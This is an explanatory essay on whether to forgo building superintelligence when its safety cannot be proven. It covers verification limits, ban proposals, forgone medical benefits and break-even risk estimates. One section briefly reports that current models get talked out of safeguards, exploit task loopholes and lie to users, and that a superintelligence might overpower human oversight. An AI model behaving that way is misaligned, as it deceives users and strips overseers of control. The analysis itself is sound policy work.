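# Weighing the costs of forgoing superintelligence when its safety cannot be shown

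## The decision, the options and the missing proof of safety

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many leading AI companies intend to, and supporters expect breakthroughs in medicine, science and economic productivity. Critics fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of them argue that nobody should build superintelligence because nobody can show in advance that it would be safe, an argument that doesn't require forecasting any particular disaster. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how to make decisions with limited knowledge, and people who agree on most of the facts disagree about that.

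Definitions of superintelligence differ in some details. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a system more capable than large organizations of humans, which is a higher bar than outperforming any one person. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a system that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly benevolent system with that ability would still count, so under the treaty any superintelligence could destroy humanity by definition, and the only open question is whether it would.

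The choice looks near because of what AI can already do. By December 2026, AI systems had constructed a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down (the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem), moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues, who list these results, estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, because chips improve 1.5 times per dollar, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years. They think progress might also hit the limits of current methods by the end of the decade. Companies are already investing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in late 2025,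 backed by more than $53 billion, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for abstaining has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can show, before building superintelligence, that it is safe. (Call this the missing-proof claim.)
2. Nobody should build what nobody can show to be safe. (Call this the burden-of-proof rule.)
3. So nobody should build superintelligence.

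The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It depends mostly on what "show" means, and the word could mean at least three things.

Showing that an AI is safe could mean proving it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, would accept an AI agent as proven safe if someone could write a program that predicts whether the agent will ever run something dangerous, a filter that blocks every dangerous request, or a verifier that certifies the agent will never create a dangerous program.

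Proof of safety could mean strong evidence, of the sort engineers assemble for aircraft and reactors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sort such evidence by how much access anyone has to the system. Engineers can test some existing systems directly and others only in part. Some systems do not exist yet but belong to a familiar kind, and licensing authorities routinely rule on those by looking at predecessors and components. Superintelligence belongs to the last group, which has no predecessors and no mature theory. Nobody can check the answer or the argument for these systems against experience, so reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning and of the process by which experts came to agree.

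The remaining standard, expert consensus, is weaker than it sounds, because experts can agree without a proof and their agreement can be mistaken. But if Barrett and colleagues are right about the evidence, it is the only one of these standards that anyone could meet before the first superintelligence exists.

### Why safety is hard to show

The formal reasons start from a limit on what any program can work out about other programs. Franco and Gershenson model an agent as a language model that can write programs and have a computer run them. Such an agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent misbehaves then requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every case. If the agent's memory and running time are capped, the question becomes answerable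 in principle, but it is still PSPACE-complete, a level of difficulty with no known fast general method. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a related result, that verifying safety stays computationally hard even when some error is tolerated. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues without the mathematics that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it keeps modifying itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out his argument premise by premise. The halting argument rules out a checker that works on every agent, but it leaves room for a proof about one particular agent designed with that proof in mind.

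The practical reasons concern how people build AI now. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody writes a modern model's behavior by hand. Training instead sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and nobody can say with certainty why the model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Users can still talk models out of their safeguards, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. The hardest problems may appear only once a system is too capable for humanity to recover from a failure, so developers could not use the usual cycle of testing, failing and fixing when they need it most. This evidence is about current methods, so it supports the claim that nobody can show safety now much better than the claim that nobody ever will.

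Nobody can currently prove superintelligence safe before building it, or collect direct evidence from a system that does not exist. If we accept this well-supported form of the missing-proof claim, does a prohibition follow?

### From missing proof to prohibition

The lack of a safety proof does not imply that we should forgo superintelligence unless we also accept the burden-of-proof rule, which is a claim about how to act that no theorem supplies. *The Alignment Trap*, for example, argues that verification is infeasible and then lists two responses that fit the mathematics equally well: limit AI to a level where verification stays feasible, or go ahead and accept a risk that nobody can remove.

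A missing proof of safety also doesn't establish how large the danger is. A system that nobody can prove safe might carry a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, or one in two. This is presumably why serious advocates of prohibition rarely rest their case on the missing proof alone. Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, that 10% is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. Because this argument relies on an estimated probability, it needs a different rule, something like "nobody should build what carries a substantial chance of killing everyone". That rule is easier to defend, though an opponent can also attack it more easily by disputing the estimate.

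The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports a prohibition but rejects the strict rule. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He says people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things, because not building it also has large downsides.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from those costs in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient weighs the surgery against going without it, rather than waiting for proof that it is safe. For people now alive, going without superintelligence means aging and death. Bostrom responds to the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies by saying that one could equally maintain "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark,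 2026, *Import AI 445*).

Barrett and colleagues break the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, into four claims: current techniques can reach superintelligence, the result would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. Even if all four are true, the case for signing a treaty now depends on two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it has to come now. Barrett and colleagues find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two far less fully.

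### Kinds of uncertainty

"Nobody knows whether it is safe" covers several situations that call for different responses. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sorts them by what anyone can say about the probabilities.

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, such as a one in 100,000 chance that a participant in some activity will die. Under *bounded uncertainty*, they know only a range, such as a chance of catastrophic harm between 1% and 10%. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, they can name the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on that number. The categories shade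 into each other, since a range as wide as 1% to 99% is barely more useful than no probability.

Some people put numbers on the risk from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. Someone who trusts such figures faces bounded uncertainty, while someone who thinks they resemble the Norway number faces Knightian uncertainty and will want a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the situation is worse than Knightian, because analysts cannot even list the harms that advanced AI might do. That is a serious problem for an insurer pricing a policy. It is less of a problem for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because we can count extinction among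 the possible harms without knowing every way it could happen.

More research could clearly reduce some of the uncertainty. For example, researchers can find out whether a method for aligning AI keeps working as models grow. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would identify harms that no one had imagined, but they do not expect it to remove the deeper ambiguity. No amount of research will produce a universal safety checker, which Franco and Gershenson proved impossible, and where the outcome depends on chance, research can at best determine the odds.

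People could learn some things only by building a superintelligence, such as how the first one would behave once it could get away with anything. Testing weaker systems reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it, and if the first superintelligence behaves badly, there may be nobody left to use what was learned. A conditional ban can end if research can settle whether its conditions are met, but a ban that requires certainty about what only building would reveal will never end, whatever its drafters intended.

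### The options

Public argument tends to offer two choices, build it or ban it. There are at least five.

1. *Build at once.* Developers go ahead as soon as they are able. This is also roughly what happens if nobody intervenes.
2. *Build after a delay.* Developers wait for a set period, use it to improve safety, and then go ahead with whatever assurance they have by then.
3. *Prohibit until conditions are met.* The ban ends when particular things become true, and not before. This is a conditional prohibition.
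4. *Prohibit for good.* No finding would reopen the question.
5. *Develop only narrow AI.* Narrow AI is AI for particular jobs, such as drug design, that stays short of general superhuman ability.

A delay expires even if nobody has learned anything useful in the meantime, while a conditional prohibition stays in force. The two can look identical for years and are easy to confuse.

Narrow AI combines well with either kind of prohibition, and most people who want a prohibition propose pairing it with narrow AI. It should still be listed as a separate option, because the more narrow AI can provide, the less people lose by forgoing superintelligence.

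Bostrom's position is a form of delay. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he finds that for many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

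### Conditional and permanent prohibitions

The best-known call for a ban is conditional. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and they would not lift it before two conditions hold:

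1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it, among them the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

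The signatories asked for scientific consensus on safety, and neither of their conditions mentions proof. Scientists could in principle reach that consensus even if no one ever proves superintelligence safe. The signatories left open how broad the consensus must be and how safe is safe enough. Critics have tended to read the Statement as requiring proof. Dean Ball, a critic whose exchange with the Statement's supporters Mowshowitz reports, objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. He added that he would have stayed silent if the text had simply opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory and former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Ball's objection has practical force, because if scientists need to study powerful systems to reach a consensus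 and the ban stops them, the condition can't be met. Mowshowitz answers that the Statement covers only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, which leaves most research unaffected.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is much more specific. Parties would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The halt would bind rivals as well as the cautious, and might last decades. The drafters suggest what could end it:

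- a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems
- an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single development project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution

They offer these as possibilities and leave the details open. But Article XV of the legal text gives the agreement "unlimited duration", and amending it takes a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. So although the ban is intended to be conditional, it is permanent by default and continues unless the two governments agree that the conditions hold.

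Advocates of permanently prohibiting superintelligence are harder to find. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement, comes close. In remarks collected by Hardin, he calls superintelligence by definition a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that were true by definition, scientists could never honestly agree that superintelligence was safe, and the Statement's first condition could never honestly be met. Yampolskiy's argument would likewise make permanent any ban that can be lifted only with a guarantee of safety.

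Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence to be built eventually, although their book's title suggests otherwise. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want to take the time to do the job properly, with narrow AI and ordinary biomedical research helping the sick in the meantime. Bostrom also wants both superintelligence and a pause, but his pause would come late and be brief. The treaty's drafters want theirs to start before the dangerous systems exist, and they worry that even five years might not be enough.

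## Estimating what is lost by not building it

Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much good people would lose by waiting for superintelligence or going without it. This loss, the forgone benefit, is the difference between a future in which somebody builds superintelligence and it works as hoped, and one in which nobody builds it but doctors, scientists and weaker AI keep making progress. People can easily overstate the loss by counting every death from cancer, since medicine would prevent some of those deaths without superintelligence.

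An estimate takes four steps:

1. Measure how much death, disease and poverty there is in a year.
2. Estimate what share of it superintelligence could eventually remove.
3. Estimate how long that would take.
4. Subtract the share that narrow AI and ordinary science would have removed by the same date.

The forgone benefit in year *t* is *B* × (*s*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)), where *B* is the yearly burden, *s*(*t*) is the share of it that would have been removed by year *t* with superintelligence, and *n*(*t*) is the share that would have been removed without it. The formula assumes that superintelligence goes well. How likely that is matters a great deal, but it is a separate question.

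### The yearly burden

Our World in Data's regularly updated page *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or a little over 170,000 a day.

The number of these deaths that come from ageing depends on how ageing-related disease is defined. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) sorts 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do the most harm. One group, which includes heart disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia, becomes increasingly harmful as people get older. It accounts for just over two-fifths of the global disease burden (years of life lost to early death plus years lived in poor health), up from about a quarter in 1990. Its share of deaths is larger still, because these diseases account for most of the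 risk of dying, while other adult diseases more often disable people than kill them.

*Measuring population ageing*, a 2019 study, used another method and counted 92 of 293 causes of illness and death as age-related, including 35 cancers. Ashwin and colleagues leave out some cancers, such as ovarian and cervical cancer, because their toll peaks late in life and then falls. They also warn that their grouping is purely statistical. It doesn't show that these diseases share a single cause that a drug could block.

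In the same data, a child born in a high-income country in 2023 could expect to live 80.2 years, and a child born in a low-income country 64.5. Much of that gap comes from a lack of medicine and sanitation that rich countries already have, so closing it requires money and organization more than discoveries. Measles, for example, fell from 3.5% of the global disease burden in 1990 to 0.45% in 2023 without advanced AI. Superintelligence might still make the world rich enough to close the gap sooner.

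### What superintelligence could cure

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), the best-known forecast of medical gains, predicts that "powerful AI" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls these guesses and says he used no rigorous method to produce the list.

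Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they often make them later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. If insight was missing, far more of it should produce far more discoveries. Amodei guesses that AI could produce ten times as many, but he doubts it could manage a hundred times as many, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

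Ashwin and colleagues calculate that eliminating every ageing-related disease would raise global life expectancy by only 17.4 years, to just over 90. Old people would still die of infections and accidents, which are more dangerous to a frail body. Raising life expectancy to 150, let alone to the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, would require slowing or reversing ageing itself, so that an 80-year-old survives pneumonia as easily as a 20-year-old does. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which are some evidence that this is possible. But slowing or reversing ageing is a much more ambitious goal than curing heart disease, and has much less evidence behind it.

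Nobody can check the forecast yet, because its timeline starts only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he keeps the same definition and says powerful AI may be one or two years away. His assumption about speed is easier to check, because drugs that AI helped to find are already in trials.

### How fast cures reach patients

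Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used its AI platform to pick the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

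AI has sped up only the beginning of drug development. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*.

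The schedule that Proffitt reports takes the full four years, which divide up as follows:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients, at about 50 sites | 26 |
| Treating the last patient for a year | 12 |
| Getting initial results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Waiting for the regulator's decision | 6 |

None of these stages is delayed by a lack of ideas about lung disease. More money and more hospitals could shorten enrollment, and a government could speed up the review. The treatment stage would still take a year, however clever the drug's designer, unless someone found an early measurement that reliably predicts how patients will do. At least half of the people diagnosed on the day of the first dose will probably die before the drug is approved, if it ever is.

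Amodei has a good reply, which is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. The evidence so far for rentosertib is encouraging but nowhere near strong enough to let anyone skip a larger test. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients on one dose in an earlier trial gained an average of 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks. A superintelligence might design drugs with much bigger effects.

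Trials also delay cures, but they don't necessarily reduce the number that arrive. If a superintelligence designed 500 good drugs in its first year and each spent four years in trials, patients would get nothing for four years and then 500 drugs at once. The supply of volunteers and hospitals would limit the number of drugs, since 500 trials the size of rentosertib's would need 160,000 patients.

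The forecast still depends on Amodei's optimistic assumption that each drug takes about one year from start to finish, with a few attempts to get it right. Rentosertib will have taken almost eleven years, so at its pace nobody would finish even a first attempt within his ten years. One drug from a small company doesn't refute him, but it shows how much has to change besides the quality of the ideas. Treatments for ageing, the largest promised benefit, will probably arrive last, because ageing takes decades and researchers would need a trustworthy early sign that a treatment is working.

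### What weaker AI can already do

Mathematical results from AI don't have to wait for trials in patients, as medical ones do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI. A computer can check every step of the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software for doing so, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

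Both sides can use this result. It supports building superintelligence by making the promised gains much more believable. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the claim that AI could solve scientific problems that no one had been able to solve is no longer speculation. The result also supports forgoing superintelligence, because Claude is not a superintelligence. If less capable AI can already do this, people can have many of the scientific gains without building anything more dangerous, and each new success by today's models leaves fewer gains that only superintelligence could provide.

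How much this reduces the estimated loss depends on what a ban allows. Claude is a general model that can also write software and give medical advice, so its success is weak evidence of what narrow AI could do. A ban that allowed today's general models but nothing more capable would keep these gains, while one that allowed only narrow AI might lose a good part of them. The same difficulty arises with Amodei's powerful AI, which may fall just short of superintelligence. A ban that allowed it would forgo few of the cures on his list, but a ban with any margin of safety would probably stop it too.

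Success in mathematics also does not carry over directly to medicine, because a computer can confirm a proof in a day, while a drug has to be tested in people. A world without superintelligence may therefore keep pace fairly easily in mathematics and software, and the advantage of having superintelligence may be slow to appear in medicine.

### How much richer people could become

Estimates of economic growth vary even more than medical ones because economists disagree about the mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) sets out models that lead to estimates at both extremes.

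In the low estimate, AI helps keep growth at about 2% a year, roughly the rate at which average American income has grown since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that period, and none produced a lasting acceleration. Jones attributes this to bottlenecks. Production requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so essential tasks that are hard to improve limit total output. When machines take over some tasks, people move into the remaining ones, which raises output steadily but not explosively.

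In his model, this contribution to growth is θ/(1 − σ), where θ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, the contribution is 2% a year. Faster automation would raise it, so AI could speed up growth even in this model.

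High estimates assume that machines do all the research. New ideas then depend on the number of machines instead of the number of researchers, and an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people. More ideas mean more output, which pays for more machines, which find more ideas. If each discovery also makes the next one easier, growth keeps accelerating. Jones's thought experiment uses a milder figure of 10% a year. At that rate, an economy would be about 17 times its original size after 30 years, compared with 1.8 times at 2%.

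The 10% is an assumption, not a forecast. Jones expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, though perhaps over 30 years rather than 5. Explosive growth depends on whether machines can do *all* the research tasks, because even a few essential tasks left to humans would bring the bottleneck back. Weaker AI is likely to leave some tasks to people, and superintelligence would leave hardly any, so explosive growth may be the benefit that narrow AI is least able to replace. That growth may also matter less to people than its size suggests, since each extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich.

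### Protection against other disasters

A superintelligence might also prevent disasters unrelated to AI. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments avoid war, counter new biological weapons and foresee the consequences of large decisions. He thinks the background risk of extinction will probably rise as other technologies improve, but he gives no figure for it here.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.1% yearly risk amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths a year, about an eighth of current annual deaths. A 1% risk amounts to 82 million, which is more than the current total. The benefit of superintelligence includes only the part of this risk that it would remove and that people could not remove by other means, such as better vaccines and arms control.

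Some of the danger that superintelligence is meant to protect against would itself come from AI. Bostrom warns that systems just short of general human ability could spread the means to make bioweapons, fill the sky with autonomous drones or set off a major war. A ban would avoid this part of the danger if it stopped development before such systems existed, but if it took effect just after they had spread, people would face the danger without superintelligence to protect them.

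### Can the substitutes deliver?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if a superintelligence worked, delaying it would mean more deaths. They answer that superintelligence would kill the same people, and that the sick have better chances with ordinary biomedicine, narrow AI and brain preservation. The first answer will not persuade readers who think catastrophe is unlikely, but the alternatives matter whatever the risk is.

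Ordinary medicine has a strong record. Ashwin and colleagues report that global life expectancy rose from 58 to 73 years between 1973 and 2023, about three years per decade. Further gains will have to come mostly from treating the diseases of old age, which are harder, because early childhood deaths have already fallen so far that eliminating every remaining infant disease would add only 3.3 years. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, halving them takes 34 years, which is probably too long for someone with advanced cancer, though a healthy 30-year-old may well live to benefit.

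Narrow AI can speed up drug discovery, as it did with rentosertib, and Zhavoronkov thinks the protein that drug blocks may play a part in more than 60 conditions. But clinical trials remain slow. Bostrom argues that AI short of AGI is therefore unlikely to cut death rates quickly, since its medicines would have to pass trials and then reach billions of people. The argument is sound, but it applies to a superintelligence's medicines too. Yet in his models, mortality falls as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully. Superintelligence's lead over narrow AI in the first years would be smaller than his models imply, unless it could do without most trials, perhaps by simulating patients accurately enough.

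Brain preservation is the only substitute that could help people who are about to die. The idea is to preserve the brain after death until medicine can restore the person. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI able to offer immortality could almost certainly revive someone from a well-preserved brain. They may be right, but nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and hardly anyone arranges to have theirs preserved. Preserving even a tenth of those who die would mean storing more than 6 million additional brains each year and maintaining them for decades. The plan also depends on a very advanced AI eventually existing, so it suits a long delay, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, much better than a permanent ban.

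Partial success by the substitutes would reduce the loss less than proportionately. Ashwin and colleagues find that progress against ageing-related diseases becomes more valuable as it continues, because each advance leaves more old people alive to benefit from the next. By 2050, halving these diseases would yield about 2.2 times the gain of cutting them by a quarter, and eliminating them would yield about 5.9 times that gain. If ordinary science managed the first half and only superintelligence could manage the second, the second half would account for 63% of the total gain (3.7 of 5.9).

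### What a delay costs and what never building costs

A worked example shows how the four steps fit together. Every number in it except the first is an assumption, and readers can substitute their own.

- *Burden:* 63 million people die each year, and the number stays constant.
- *Share:* superintelligence could eventually prevent two-thirds of these deaths, or 42 million a year, in the sense of postponing them for a long time.
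- *Speed:* trials and distribution take ten years, and then all the benefits arrive at once.
- *Other progress:* without superintelligence, medicine reduces those 42 million deaths by 2% a year, the pace at which cancer death rates are falling. If narrow AI doubles the pace, it reduces them by 4% a year.

A successful superintelligence launched today would start saving lives in year 10. By then, other progress at 2% a year would have reduced the 42 million annual deaths to 34 million. A one-year delay would therefore result in about 34 million more deaths. Each further year of delay would add to that total, but by a shrinking number as ordinary medicine improves.

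| Superintelligence arrives | Deaths it would have prevented, if other progress is 2% a year | If other progress is 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year later | 34 million | 28 million |
| 10 years later | 314 million | 234 million |
| 50 years later | 1.09 billion | 607 million |
| Never | 1.72 billion | 698 million |

If superintelligence is safe, even a one-year delay loses more than half as many lives as the world now loses in a year from all causes. Narrow AI hardly reduces this loss, because it has little time to make a difference, but it cuts the loss from a permanent ban by almost 60%. The availability of narrow AI is therefore a stronger argument for waiting a long time, or forever, than for waiting a year.

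How much worse a permanent ban is than a long delay also depends on the assumed rate of progress in ordinary medicine. At 2% a year, waiting 50 years loses about 64% as much as never building superintelligence. At 4%, it loses 87% as much, because ordinary medicine would by then have achieved most of what superintelligence could.

The table counts a death postponed by 5 years the same as one postponed by 500, so it understates the loss if superintelligence could stop ageing. It also leaves out wealth and protection from other disasters. Other choices may overstate the loss. The figures for 50 years and for never include many people who haven't been born yet, and not everyone agrees that they should count. The ten-year wait for trials may also be too short. If it were 20 years, a one-year delay would lead to 28 million deaths instead of 34 million at the slower pace of other progress.

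A breakthrough outside AI could change the estimated loss more than any of these adjustments. Bostrom asks what would happen if people became confident that, within five years, medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, since the first 5 years would be at today's rate and the other 45 at a tenth of it. People who want a long pause therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing, because nothing else would reduce deaths during the pause as much.

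## How much risk the benefits would justify

Superintelligence might save hundreds of millions of lives, or it might kill everyone. Published estimates of the highest risk of extinction that the benefits would justify range from less than 0.3% to 97%. The estimates use nearly the same calculation, so almost all of the variation comes from the inputs.

### The break-even calculation

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that building superintelligence leads either to success, with value *S*, or to catastrophe, with value *C*, and that not building it leads to an ordinary future with value *N*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC*. The break-even risk is the probability at which this equals *N*:

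*p*\* = (*S* − *N*) / (*S* − *C*)

Building has the higher expected value only if the probability of catastrophe is below *p*\*. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, and death counts as zero, the formula simplifies to *p*\* = 1 − *N*/*S*, which depends only on how good success is relative to the ordinary future. A success twice as good as the ordinary future justifies a risk of up to 50%, one ten times as good justifies up to 90%, and one 10% better justifies only up to about 9%.

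*N* includes everything that medicine and narrow AI would achieve without superintelligence, so each success by the substitutes lowers the break-even risk.

*C* need not be zero. The models below count only extinction, but people might survive a permanent loss of human control. If they lived comfortably, *C* would be positive and the break-even risk would rise. *C* could also be negative, for example if powerful people used superintelligence to hold everyone else in inescapable servitude, as one reader who commented on Bostrom's paper feared. If catastrophe were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk would stay below 50% however good success was.

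### Where 97% comes from

Bostrom measures value in years of life for people alive now. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence stopped ageing, everyone might face the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

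His general formula also allows life to get better as well as longer:

*p*\* = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the rate after a success (1/1,400). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ represent how good a year of life is before and after a success. The break-even risk would rise to 98.6% if each year became twice as good, and to 99.7% if it became ten times as good.

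Bostrom also works out a less optimistic case, in which success raises remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60. The break-even risk is then 33% if life gets no better, and 67% if it gets twice as good.

The medical estimates from the previous section imply break-even risks within this range. If people with 40 years left gained the 17.4 years that Ashwin and colleagues expect from ending every ageing-related disease, the break-even risk would be about 30%. Amodei's 150-year lifespan would leave a 30-year-old with 120 years to live instead of 40, which raises it to 67%. Only stopping ageing itself would bring it close to 97%.

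The evidence for that is thin, but the break-even risk stays high even if the chance of such long lives is small. Suppose a safe superintelligence had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise gave them 60. The average would be 194 years, 140 of them from the 10% chance, and the break-even risk would still be 79%. If ordinary medicine added ten years by itself, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 96% in the optimistic case, but from 33% to 17% in the 60-year case.

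Bostrom does not think a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's tables label these figures "acceptable AI-risk". In the discussion under the paper, he wrote that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading. Given its assumptions, the calculation shows only that building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. It ignores who gets the extra years, and whether the thousandth year is worth as much to someone as the fiftieth. He also said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and would not defend looking only at people now alive as the correct view all things considered.

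### Surgery and Russian roulette

Yampolskiy and other critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player who survives has only the life he would have had anyway, so *S* equals *N* and the break-even risk is zero. If the comparison is right, the benefits of superintelligence would not justify even a tiny risk.

Bostrom prefers to compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery. In his example, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live only several more months without a bypass operation, but many years in better health if the operation works. *S* is far larger than *N*, so a large risk can be worth taking.

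People who argue over these analogies disagree about the ratio of *S* to *N*. Bostrom is right that everyone now alive will die in the ordinary future, which no version of the Russian roulette analogy accounts for. But his surgery analogy has weaknesses too. Surgeons know the odds from thousands of earlier operations, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. The patient also chooses to take the risk, and risks only one life. And humanity does not have a fatal disease, as the patient does, just because each of its members will die.

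### Would anyone take such a gamble?

Most people would refuse gambles that the simple calculation recommends. Bostrom himself gives the example of a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining years and tails kills you immediately. Flipping and declining give the same expected years of life, so by that calculation one bonus year for heads should make the flip worth taking. Yet he thinks few people would accept the flip, and that they might still refuse with the bonus year or $10,000 added. People who won't take a 50% risk of death to double their lives would presumably also refuse a 97% risk to multiply them by 35.

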